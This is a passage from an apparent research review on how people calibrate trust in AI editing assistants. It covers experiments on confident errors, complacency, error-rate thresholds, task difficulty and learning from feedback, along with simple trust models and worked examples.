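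The fall in confidence may have been reasonable, since the researchers had described the model as sophisticated, yet fewer than one in five of its predictions came within 5 percentiles. But people misjudged how the model compared with them. Their own predictions came that close only about one time in seven, and their self-confidence didn't fall to match. So trust in the model may have become better calibrated even as people made worse choices about whether to rely on it.

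Algorithm aversion is probably weaker in editing than in the forecasting experiment, because someone using an editing assistant can keep most of an edit and fix the rest. Participants in the experiment had to commit to one forecaster for all ten students. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

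People don't seem to reject algorithms by default, either. Schaap, a communication researcher at Radboud University, describes three experiments with 841 people on financial and romantic decisions, which found only limited evidence of a general aversion to algorithms. This is compatible with the 2015 results, in which people who hadn't seen the model's predictions were more confident in the model than in themselves.

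### Mistakes made with confidence

How much an error lowers trust depends partly on whether the user had any warning. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants played a betting game with a simulated question-answering program. They saw a question, the program's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They then judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

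In the control group, the program answered 60 questions and was right about 70% of the time. Its confidence was a useful guide because it was 45% to 85% confident in its right answers and 20% to 55% confident in its wrong ones. Other participants saw the same kind of answers, except that starting at the eleventh question, the program gave a short run of wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence. The researchers varied the length of this run.

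| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
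| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

The drop in bets after a single confident error could be due to chance. Three errors clearly lowered bets and five lowered them further, but seven or nine had no greater effect than five. Participants who had seen five confident errors had recovered their judgement by the last 20 answers, judging 90% of them correctly, almost as many as the control group. Their confidence stayed low, and they still bet 5.3 cents instead of 6.8.

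The frequency of errors alone can't explain these results. The control group saw about 18 wrong answers in 60, but its bets rose early in the game and stayed high. Five additional errors were enough to lower bets when the program gave them with high confidence. Five correct answers given with low confidence were also misleading, but they lowered bets much less.

An editing assistant can produce similar surprises, as Opus 5 did in WordEval when it returned finished documents that contained errors. If the betting game's results apply here, a user who later discovers several of those errors may lose more trust than the error rate warrants.

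The bets are an imperfect measure of trust. People bet on their own judgement, so someone certain that the program was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. A low bet shows that the person doubted their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they may not have expected the program to fail. The game also lasted less than seven minutes on average, too short to show whether trust would recover over weeks of use.

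### When failures count for more than successes

A simple model shows what happens if people give more weight to failures than to successes. Let *S* be the number of successful edits a user has seen, *F* the number of failures, and *w* the weight of a failure relative to a success:

trust = *S* ÷ (*S* + *w* × *F*)

If *w* is 1, trust is just the observed success rate. Over many edits by an assistant with reliability *r*, trust settles at:

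*r* ÷ (*r* + *w* × (1 − *r*))

If a failure affects users' trust three times as much as a success, trust in an assistant that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The weight of three is only an illustration, but it shows how the gap between trust and reliability depends on how reliable the assistant is.

| Reliability | Trust settles at | Under-trust |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 27 points |
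| 80% | 57% | 23 points |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 95% | 86% | 9 points |
| 99% | 97% | 2 points |

More experience with the assistant doesn't close these gaps between trust and reliability, because users have enough evidence but weigh it wrongly. The gap is largest when the assistant is right about 63% of the time and almost disappears when it rarely fails.

The model assumes that users notice every failure. If they notice only a third of the 90% reliable assistant's failures and count the rest as successes, trust settles at 91%, because the missed failures almost exactly offset the extra weight users give to the ones they notice. If they notice only one failure in ten, trust settles at 97%, so they over-trust the assistant even though they react strongly to the errors they see.

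How quickly trust recovers depends on whether old failures count less over time. Suppose they don't, and trust is the share of edits that were right, with each failure counted three times. If nine of the first ten edits are right, trust is 75%, and five failures in a row then lower it to 33%. If the assistant returns to 90% reliability, trust reaches about 61% after 45 more edits and 72% after about 290.

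In a version of the model with fading memory, each success closes 5% of the gap between the user's trust and 100%, and each failure removes 15% of their current trust. As in the model without fading, trust settles at 75% and falls to 33% after the five failures, but here it averages about 72% after 45 more edits. In the betting game, people who had seen five confident errors bet no more in the last 20 questions than before. This result fits the model without fading better, although that model also predicts some recovery.

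### Complacency

In research on automation, complacency means failing to monitor a system closely enough to catch its errors. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied it in 40 people using a flight simulation (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). Over four 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They also had to spot any it missed.

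For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at spotting the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, however, people caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

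The experiment is better evidence about steady reliability than about rare errors, because some people in the constant condition had a routine that missed many malfunctions. It also suggests that complacency depends on having something else to do. By analogy, someone who reviews edits while writing the next section may miss more errors than someone who only reviews. A long run of similar edits may also make users less watchful than a mix of tasks, some of which the assistant does well and some badly, though the experiment did not test this.

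In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation that combines 22 studies, Schuler (2024) found evidence that people check less as errors become rarer. In each study, people did at least two tasks at once with help from an imperfect warning system. When the share of warnings that were genuine rose by 10 percentage points, people acted on unchecked warnings about 7 points more often and checked warnings about 5 points less often. When the share of the system's silences that were correct rose by 10 points, people accepted silences unchecked about 9 points more often and checked them about 9 points less often. The checking rates come from only three articles for warnings and two for silences.

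A user who trusts a proofreading assistant's corrections because they are nearly always right may have no good reason to trust the sentences the assistant didn't change.

People can reasonably check an assistant's work less as it becomes more reliable. They are complacent only if they check less than the error rate and the harm from a missed error justify.

### Why a 1% error rate is hard to learn

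Very rare errors are hard to learn about, even for users who notice every one. Suppose an assistant makes an error in 1% of edits and the errors are independent. Someone who tries it for an afternoon and gets 20 edits has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no errors. Over months of use and 200 edits, the chance of seeing at least one is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

Twenty edits without an error are weak evidence that an assistant's error rate is as low as 1%. An assistant that fails on 5% of edits has a 36% chance of completing 20 without an error, so a clean run is only about 2.3 times as likely with a 1% error rate. Even an assistant that fails on 14% of edits has about a 5% chance of a clean run.

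Suppose an assistant gets 99% of its edits right. A user who sees only 20 edits can't observe that rate, because a single error lowers it from 100% to 95%. About 82% of users will see no errors and may conclude that the assistant never fails, which would over-trust it by 1 point. About 17% will see exactly one error. If they give it three times the weight of a success, their trust would be 19 ÷ (19 + 3), or 86%, which is 13 points too low.

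With a 1% error rate, checking is worthwhile only if a missed error would cause more than 100 times as much trouble as the check. That is rarely true of a spelling fix. But if a tenant can reread an AI-edited letter in a minute, rereading is worthwhile when a missing condition would cause more than 100 minutes of trouble, as a dispute over rent easily could. Someone who sends many such letters would still have to reread 100, on average, to find one error, so nearly every check would seem like wasted time even though checking was worthwhile overall.

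### Is an assistant worse than nothing below 70%?

Researchers often cite Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review for the claim that an automated aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75%. It adds that people may keep relying on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it. If the same is true of editing, users could keep using an assistant for tasks where it wastes their time.

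The 70% threshold comes from aids that diagnose whether something is wrong, and it doesn't transfer to editing. If faults and normal readings are equally common, guessing is right half the time, so an aid that is right 70% of the time is closer to guessing than to perfect accuracy. But random changes to a table would almost never produce the table the user wanted, so an assistant that restructures 70% of tables correctly does much better than chance.

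For editing, the threshold depends on time. Let *h* be the time the user needs to make the edit by hand, *a* the time to ask the assistant and wait, and *c* the time to check the result. Suppose that checks catch every failure and the user then does the edit by hand. Using the assistant takes *a* + *c* + (1 − *r*) × *h* on average, so it saves time when:

*r* > (*a* + *c*) ÷ *h*

If a table takes 20 minutes to make by hand, 1 minute to request and 5 minutes to check, the assistant saves time when it gets more than 30% of tables right. If it gets 60% right, it reduces the average time from 20 minutes to 14. If a spelling fix takes 10 seconds by hand, 2 seconds to request and 6 seconds to check, the assistant has to be right more than 80% of the time. The table threshold would be lower if the user could repair a bad table instead of starting again. Both thresholds would be higher if the user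 missed some errors when checking.

### Choosing a tool with a known error rate

In *To Use or Not to Use*, Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people make this trade-off well. In their online experiment, 508 people filled in 225-cell grids with four colours to match a picture. They could fill in every cell by hand or use a simulated AI tool called Assisted Fill, which coloured the whole grid after a wait but got some cells wrong. They had to find and fix every wrong cell before they could finish. The errors were noticeable but not obvious.

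The researchers set the delay between 0 and 210 seconds, and the error rate between 0% and 75%, which is no better than colouring at random. Each person completed one grid by hand and another with the tool, after being told its delay and error rate. They then answered two questions, which reminded them that the aim was to finish as quickly as possible:

- With the error rate they had just experienced, how long would they be willing to wait for the tool?
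- With the delay they had just experienced, how high an error rate would they accept?

The researchers used each person's own times to calculate the delay and error rate below which the tool would save time. In the paper's example, a player took 180 seconds by hand. With Assisted Fill, the player waited 150 seconds and then spent 50 seconds fixing a grid with 35% errors. At that error rate, the tool would save time with any delay under 130 seconds (180 − 50), but the player was willing to wait only 45. With a delay of 150 seconds, 30 seconds remained for repairs. The player had fixed about 1.6 cells a second, so there was time to fix 47 cells, or an error rate of 21%, but the player would accept only 10%.

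Qiao and colleagues defined over-reliance as using the tool when working by hand would be faster, and under-reliance as working by hand when the tool would be faster. People generally chose well when the tool was both quick and accurate or both slow and inaccurate, and their mistakes were concentrated between these extremes.

| | Used the tool too little | Used the tool too much |
|---|---|---|
| How long would you wait? | Errors 5–15%, delay 25–100 seconds | Errors 50–75%, delay 0–25 seconds |
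| How many errors would you accept? | Errors 10–50%, delay 0–30 seconds | Errors 0–10%, delay 120–210 seconds |

The researchers conclude that people over-rely on tools that are fast but error-prone and on tools that are accurate but slow. The evidence is stronger for slow, accurate tools, because over-reliance on them appears in the answers to both the question about waiting and the question about errors. For tools with delays under 30 seconds, the answers about waiting show over-reliance when errors are common, but the answers about errors show that people use the tools too little at almost every error rate.

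The wording of the questions may explain part of the conflict. Someone who would never use a tool with 75% errors had no obvious way to say so when asked how long they would wait, because even the lowest answer, 0 seconds, counted as choosing the tool if it worked instantly. This could have inflated over-reliance on fast, error-prone tools. However, the answers about errors also show some over-reliance when the delay was 30 to 60 seconds and the error rate was above 40%.

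Participants knew the error rate, so over-trust doesn't explain their over-reliance. They either misjudged how long the repairs would take or cared about something besides speed. Two-thirds said they had estimated how long each method would take, about 39% mentioned a gut feeling about what was tolerable, and 27% mentioned fun or effort. None of these strategies made much difference to how well people chose. Users of an editing assistant could therefore have perfectly calibrated trust in it and still use it for the wrong tasks.

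The example player also shows how far the break-even point can be from 70%. If that player kept fixing about 1.6 cells a second, an instant tool with 75% errors would leave 107 seconds of repairs, which is still more than a minute faster than the 180 seconds needed to colour by hand. But players had to fix every error before finishing, so errors only slowed them down, whereas errors in a real document may never be fixed.

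### Do people mind errors that are easy to fix?

Roy, Zhang and Vogel (2019), in *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*, studied how the ease of correcting an automated result affects people's willingness to use automation. In an online game with a simulated crane, 750 people could use automation or work manually. When they could easily modify the automated result by hand, their satisfaction stayed the same even when the automation was very inaccurate.

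However, users may be satisfied with an assistant without trusting it, because they can expect it to fail and still be happy if they can fix its mistakes quickly. Most participants also strongly preferred manual control, although it was much slower, even when the manual controls were very poor. Like the players who wouldn't wait for a moderately good Assisted Fill, they gave up time that automation could have saved.

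An easy way to fix errors helps only users who notice them. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, a 2025 study of spreadsheet assistants, 13 of 20 participants felt less in control with an assistant that carried out the whole task by itself, because they couldn't tell whether complex results were accurate. Nine said they valued the detailed step-by-step instructions from another assistant, which helped them check the automation and reduce errors.

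## How does the difficulty of the task affect trust?

Difficulty affects how often an assistant makes mistakes, how long its work takes to check, and how confident users are of doing the task alone. Users have reason to rely less on an assistant that makes more mistakes, but those who doubt their own ability have reason to rely on it more. Users may also accept an edit unread if checking it would take an hour. A harder task can therefore lower users' trust in the assistant while increasing their reliance on it.

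The tasks people find difficult aren't always the ones assistants get wrong. In WordEval, people did much worse on tasks that combined several commands than on single commands, while Opus 5 did only slightly worse. Someone who guessed its reliability from how hard those tasks looked would have been badly wrong. The same approach would have been roughly right in DocOps, where GPT-5.5 did far worse on jobs with several documents than on single edits.

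### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied people running a simulated pasteurization plant, who could use three automatic controllers or work by hand. Over four experiments, they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in themselves. Lee and Moray (1994) drew a simple rule from this research: people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise work by hand.

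Suppose a writer expects an assistant to get 95% of spelling fixes right, compared with 98% when the writer does them by hand, and 60% of table restructurings right, compared with 40% by hand. The writer trusts the assistant much less with tables. But trust minus self-confidence is −3 points for spelling and +20 for tables, so by Lee and Moray's rule the writer corrects the spelling by hand and leaves the tables to the assistant.

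If both estimates are accurate, that is the right choice. But the writer then has to decide whether the new table is any good. Someone who can't write a spreadsheet formula usually can't tell by reading one whether it is correct, so low self-confidence can increase reliance where errors are hardest to see. This is less of a problem with pictures, because the photographer may notice that the bride's hand looks wrong even without being able to repaint it.

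The rule predicts behaviour better in some studies than in others. Lee's model used operators' trust and self-confidence over time, along with their individual leanings towards manual or automatic control, to explain between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of the controllers. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found a much weaker relationship. In the last of three experiments, participants had to detect hostile ships and could choose whether to use an automated aid. Trust minus self-confidence had a correlation of 0.32 with use of the aid, which accounts for about 10% of the variation. The correlation was −0.28 for self-confidence alone and 0.12 for trust alone. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Patton's figure is a simple correlation that doesn't account for individual leanings, as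 Lee's model did. Still, if Patton's numbers are typical, how much someone trusts an assistant is a very weak predictor of whether they will use it.

Patton also varied the difficulty by showing 2, 15 or 28 ships. Between 2 and 15 ships, use of the aid rose a lot and self-confidence fell, but both barely changed between 15 and 28. In an earlier warehouse experiment, a harder version of the task changed neither self-confidence nor use of the automation. Both results suggest that difficulty matters mainly when it makes people doubt themselves, although the number of ships still predicted use after Patton accounted for self-confidence.

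People's confidence in themselves is often misplaced. Among Patton's participants, it correlated with performance at only 0.20, and in the second experiment the people whom the aid helped most were no more likely to use it. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by He and colleagues in which people who were bad at logical reasoning tended to overrate themselves and relied on AI too little. Users who overrate their own editing may likewise use an assistant too little.

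In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) used a task closer to editing. They asked 200 Americans to write plans for four events, such as a staff retreat and a camping trip, with the option of seeing an AI-written plan first. Participants chose to see it 81% of the time. They were more likely to do so if they had high confidence in the AI or low confidence in themselves, and both also predicted how closely they stuck to the AI's text. Of the plans people wrote after seeing the AI's version, 53% were more than 80% similar to it on the researchers' measure.

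The researchers had removed one key step from each AI plan without telling anyone, a silent error like the missing condition in the tenant's letter. That step appeared in 30% of the plans by people who declined the AI's help and in 15% of the plans by people who took it. Overall, though, the plans of people who took the help covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for those who declined it. Since people chose whether to see the AI's plan, those who did might have been more likely to forget the step anyway. But neither confidence in the AI nor self-confidence predicted whether a plan included it.

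### When the result is hard to check

In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) asked people to fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Participants did worse when the monitoring was more mentally demanding. They also did worse as the system became more reliable, while their trust in it went up. The article is based on Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which also found that performance on the demanding monitoring tasks kept getting worse as people gained experience.

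So complacency seems to be worst when a system rarely fails and its output takes real thought to check. A good assistant's work on a large spreadsheet fits that description. The comparison with pilots is imperfect, because a pilot can't stop flying to study a display. A user can set aside half an hour to go through the spreadsheet, though they may not do so.

Long edits may also make users less strict. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite research by Ackerman showing that the longer people spent on a reasoning problem, the less certain they needed to be before giving an answer, even when they could have said "I don't know". Someone checking a 30-page contract might similarly accept a clause on page 28 that they would have questioned on page 2. Tankelevitch and colleagues also cite evidence that people think an answer is more likely to be right when it appears quickly. They suspect that the speed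 and fluency of generative AI could make users overconfident in its output and in their own ability to judge it, but they present this as a question for future experiments.

Some users who skip difficult checks are being sensible, because the check would take more time than it saves. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of paragraph edits wrong, a check takes 1 minute, and a missed error wastes 30. Not checking loses 1.5 minutes on average, so the user should check. Now suppose the assistant gets 30% of workbook restructurings wrong, a check takes 40 minutes, and a missed error wastes two hours. Not checking loses 36 minutes on average, so a full check isn't worth it. With these invented figures, a perfectly calibrated user checks every paragraph edit but skips the full check on workbook restructurings, even though they are six times as likely to be wrong. Spot-checking a few important cells may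 be better than checking everything or nothing.

### Errors on easy tasks

People who see a colleague get a simple sum wrong tend to doubt that colleague's harder calculations too. This is reasonable, because failing an easy task can be stronger evidence of poor performance on hard tasks than failing a hard one. Suppose half of all bookkeepers are able and get 95% of easy jobs and 70% of hard jobs right, while the other half are weak and get 60% and 10% right. Before seeing any work, an employer should expect a new bookkeeper to get 40% of hard jobs right. That figure drops to 25% if the bookkeeper fails a hard job and to 17% if the bookkeeper fails an easy one, because able bookkeepers rarely fail easy jobs.

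In *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux show that people apply the same reasoning to AI, which they call "performance anthropomorphism". When people predicted how an AI would do on standardized maths questions, both their initial expectations and their revisions were consistent with how they would judge a human. But the AI's performance was unrelated to how hard humans found the questions. If the bookkeeper's results on easy and hard jobs were also unrelated, the employer should have stayed at 40% after the easy failure, and the revised estimate would have been 23 points too low.

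Other experiments also found that errors on easy tasks do extra damage to trust. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed 225 people the output of made-up programs that sorted sentences by whether the writer was describing a laptop or a jacket. A sentence that mentions pockets and a hood is easy to sort, while one that says only that the writer wants to buy a cheap one is impossible. Three of the programs were right 73% of the time, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, another on difficult ones and the third on impossible ones. Participants thought the program that failed on easy sentences was the least accurate and the one that failed on impossible sentences the most accurate. Since all three had the same accuracy, at least two of the groups must have misjudged their program on average.

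This doesn't prove that people reason about the programs as they would about bookkeepers. People may simply have counted the errors they noticed, and nobody can see that a program has wrongly sorted a sentence that could be about either product. Papenmeier and colleagues expected this when they designed the experiment. They also found that a program with perfect accuracy seemed less accurate when its sentences included difficult and impossible ones, apparently because people marked it down for correct answers they couldn't recognize as correct.

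Errors on easy tasks may lower trust because people notice them. In that case, an editing assistant that makes only subtle mistakes will get more trust than it deserves, however many it makes. Or people may take easy errors as a sign of general incompetence, in which case one silly typo could put a user off an assistant that handles difficult restructuring very well.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. In experiments with an automated aid for finding targets, people who had seen the aid fail on easy targets also trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones, and they performed worse overall. The number of errors they saw wouldn't by itself explain why they also doubted the aid on difficult targets.

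The size of the effect varies. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched an AI highlight people near railway tracks and rated its performance. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when the person was easy to see. Most of the penalty was therefore for missing a person at all, perhaps because a train could injure or kill them.

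Judging AI by human standards can mislead people because its abilities are uneven in ways they don't expect, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". For example, GPT-5.4 responded to a one-line bug by inserting 60 lines. A manager might reasonably stop giving complicated work to a human programmer who did that, but it is poor evidence of how the model would handle a complicated job.

MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes a survey in which participants saw a question that a person or a language model had got right or wrong, then predicted whether the same person or model would answer a related question correctly. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 examples across 79 tasks. Participants predicted people's performance quite well but were much worse at predicting language models' performance. They also changed their minds about a model more after a wrong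 answer than after a right one.

### Bidding for a diagram generator

Most of these studies asked people for ratings or predictions. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks also make people less willing to use a tool when money is at stake. The participants were 577 US adults, and the tool turned written instructions into diagrams like those in slides and project plans.

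In the first phase, each participant looked at ten attempts by the tool. For each, they saw a sketch of the intended diagram and instructions supposedly written by somebody else, and earned $0.10 for correctly predicting whether the tool would succeed. The diagrams had three to seven nodes, either in a straight line or with one complication such as a fork. Participants saw the tool make one, three or five errors. Half the groups saw the errors on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw them on the most complex. The attempts ran roughly from easiest to hardest or the reverse, which made the pattern easier to spot. A summary at the end gave the error rate.

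In the second phase, participants wrote their own instructions for eight more diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool carry them out. A success would earn them $0.50. The researchers used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which works like this:

1. The participant names the most they would pay to use the tool, out of money the researchers have given them.
2. The computer draws a price at random.
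3. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant pays the price, not the bid, and uses the tool. Otherwise they pay nothing and don't use it.

The method gives people a reason to bid what they think the chance is worth, because their bid affects only whether they buy, not the price. Suppose someone thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, which makes one use worth $0.30 on average. If they bid $0.20 and the price is $0.25, they miss an average gain of $0.05. If they bid $0.40 and the price is $0.35, they overpay by $0.05.

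Participants bid less after seeing more errors, with a mean of $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. The mean bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). The difference was no larger when participants saw several errors.

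The result doesn't rule out a modest effect. Given its margin of error, easy errors could lower bids by about 3 cents more than hard ones, which is as much as two extra errors lowered them. Anthis and colleagues also confirmed a prediction that three easy errors would lower bids about as much as five hard ones, but they counted any gap under 5 cents as a match. Two extra errors moved bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the prediction would probably have passed that test even if difficulty made no difference.

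Before and after the task, participants rated statements about AI, such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Those who had seen easy errors became slightly less positive than those who had seen hard ones (p = 0.036). The evidence is weak because this was a one-sided test on a secondary measure, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.07. If the effect is real, people may think less of AI after an easy error without becoming less willing to pay for it.

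Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to make the tool seem unpredictable. To explain why bids barely changed, they distinguish alignment, which is whether a tool's strengths match what the user expected, from clarity, which is how sure the user is of what those strengths are. People rely without hesitation on a calculator, which is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In the experiment, users could learn that the tool failed on simple diagrams as easily as they could learn that it failed on complex ones. The researchers suggest testing a pattern that is harder to see, such as errors that depend on unusual characters in the labels. They expect such a pattern to reduce reliance more than an odd but obvious one does.

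The mean bids don't show whether participants learned the error pattern. Someone who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid little for those and a lot for complex ones, and someone who learned the opposite should do the reverse. Both could have the same average bid over the eight diagrams, even though the pattern had strongly affected each bid.

Easy errors did lower bids in one group, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. Those in this group who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. They also bid 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely and had seen the same five easy errors. Perhaps people who follow AI have already heard that it fails at simple things, while others still judge it as they would a person. But this finding comes from an exploratory analysis with dozens of comparisons, and although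 the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the finding needs to be replicated.

Figures from Anthis and colleagues allow a rough comparison between the bids and the tool's value, though the researchers didn't make this comparison themselves. With a reward of $0.50, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth $0.45 per use. The last column divides the mean bid by the reward.

| Errors in ten attempts | Average value of one use | Mean bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
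|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |

The value fell by 20 cents but the bids fell by only 6, less than a third as much as they should have, so the bids had poor resolution. If we take the bids at face value, participants also under-trusted the tool at every error rate, by 36 points at the lowest and 8 at the highest.

These bids may not reflect poor calibration alone. Participants wrote their own instructions in the second phase, so a low bid may reflect doubt about their own writing. If they thought that only 60% of their instructions were good enough, the tool would have been worth 27, 21 and 15 cents to them. The first figure matches the bid after one error exactly, but the predicted fall of 12 cents is twice the actual fall. Participants may also have disliked the risk of paying and getting nothing. That would explain low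 bids, but not why they fell so little, because people who dislike risk normally discount a 50% chance more than a 90% one. Ten attempts are also a small sample, so someone who began with no idea of the success rate should have estimated it at about 83%, 67% and 50%. Even then, the tool's value would have fallen by about 17 cents. These explanations can account for much of the apparent under-trust, but not easily for the poor resolution.

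### One assistant, several tasks

The diagram experiment varied difficulty within one kind of task. People who use an editing assistant often move between tasks that have little in common. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied what happens to trust when they do. In the experiment, 240 Americans used a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order: deciding whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of a task's ten rounds, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

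Participants carried their expectations from one task to the next. When their estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. At that rate, a user who finishes a batch of spelling fixes expecting 95% success might start on tables with an estimate 6 points higher than a user who finishes expecting 75%.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. The assistant was the same each time, and someone who knows nothing about its travel planning can reasonably take its grammar as a clue. It would be a mistake to keep relying on that clue once better evidence arrives. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found signs of this mistake. People expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

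Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but not by enough. To work out how far the estimates should move, the researchers had asked participants beforehand what they would think if the assistant's next answer were right, and what they would think if it were wrong. Someone whose estimate would barely move must hold their opening belief firmly, as if it rested on many earlier answers. The correct change after each answer is then:

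change = (outcome − expected success rate) ÷ (*n*₀ + *t*)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n*₀ is the number of answers that the initial belief counts for, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far. If someone expects 80% of answers to be right, their belief counts for nine answers, and the first answer is wrong, their estimate should fall by 0.8 ÷ 10, or 8 points. On average, participants' estimates moved about half as far as the formula requires. Because *n*₀ came from their own predictions, they reacted less to the evidence than those predictions implied.

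Suppose a user expects the assistant to get 85% of tables right and gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed edits. If the user then sees it get six of ten tables right, the estimate should fall to 72.5%. A user who adjusts only half as much will still expect about 79%, which is 19 points too high if the true rate is 60%. Slow learning may also help explain why the bids for the diagram generator fell so little.

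People decided whether to let the assistant answer in a way that fitted Lee and Moray's rule fairly well. When Biswas and colleagues considered trust and self-confidence together, 10 extra points of trust raised the odds of handing over the question by about 21%, and 10 extra points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Trust mattered most in grammar, where the assistant was worst, and least in the picture questions, where people were already handing over most of the work.

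The design can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the assistant's accuracy, because the assistant was always 30% accurate on grammar and 90% accurate on pictures. Participants also had to accept or refuse the assistant's answer before seeing it, whereas users of an editing assistant can look at an edit before deciding.

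## Does trust become more accurate as people use the assistant?

Trust becomes more accurate with use when people find out whether the assistant was right, and may not improve at all when they don't. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on advice about factual questions. Other studies have tracked people's trust while they wrote essays and code. These show that trust changes, but rarely whether it becomes more accurate, because most didn't score the assistant's work.

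### Learning with and without the answers

Outcome feedback is information from outside the assistant about whether its output was correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an AI adviser that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

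Over the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
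| Experiment 1: feedback, participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, participant sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, participant sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4: feedback, participant sure | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The third experiment is the strongest test because the researchers randomly assigned who got feedback. In that experiment, the adviser that had been wrong was slightly more persuasive when people got no feedback (48% versus 38%), though the difference could be due to chance.

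The adviser was always wrong on the last question of that experiment, so the 67% who followed the helpful adviser gave up a correct answer, in which they had averaged 95% confidence. Switching was still reasonable, because the adviser had been right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. Feedback had made their trust fit the adviser's record, but it couldn't help them spot the one wrong answer.

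Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI starts high and then falls. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, while human advisers persuaded 50%. In the first experiment, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it on the first question and 35% on the fourth.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because people also seem to trust an adviser more when they can see its good record. In the third experiment, the helpful adviser persuaded 67% of people who received feedback and 38% of those who didn't. With about 50 people in each group, a gap that size is unlikely to be chance. In the fourth, the researchers' planned comparison showed no significant rise in the helpful AI's success, but they acknowledge that the comparison was poorly designed. A fairer comparison, which they added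 afterwards, showed a rise from 74% to 90%.

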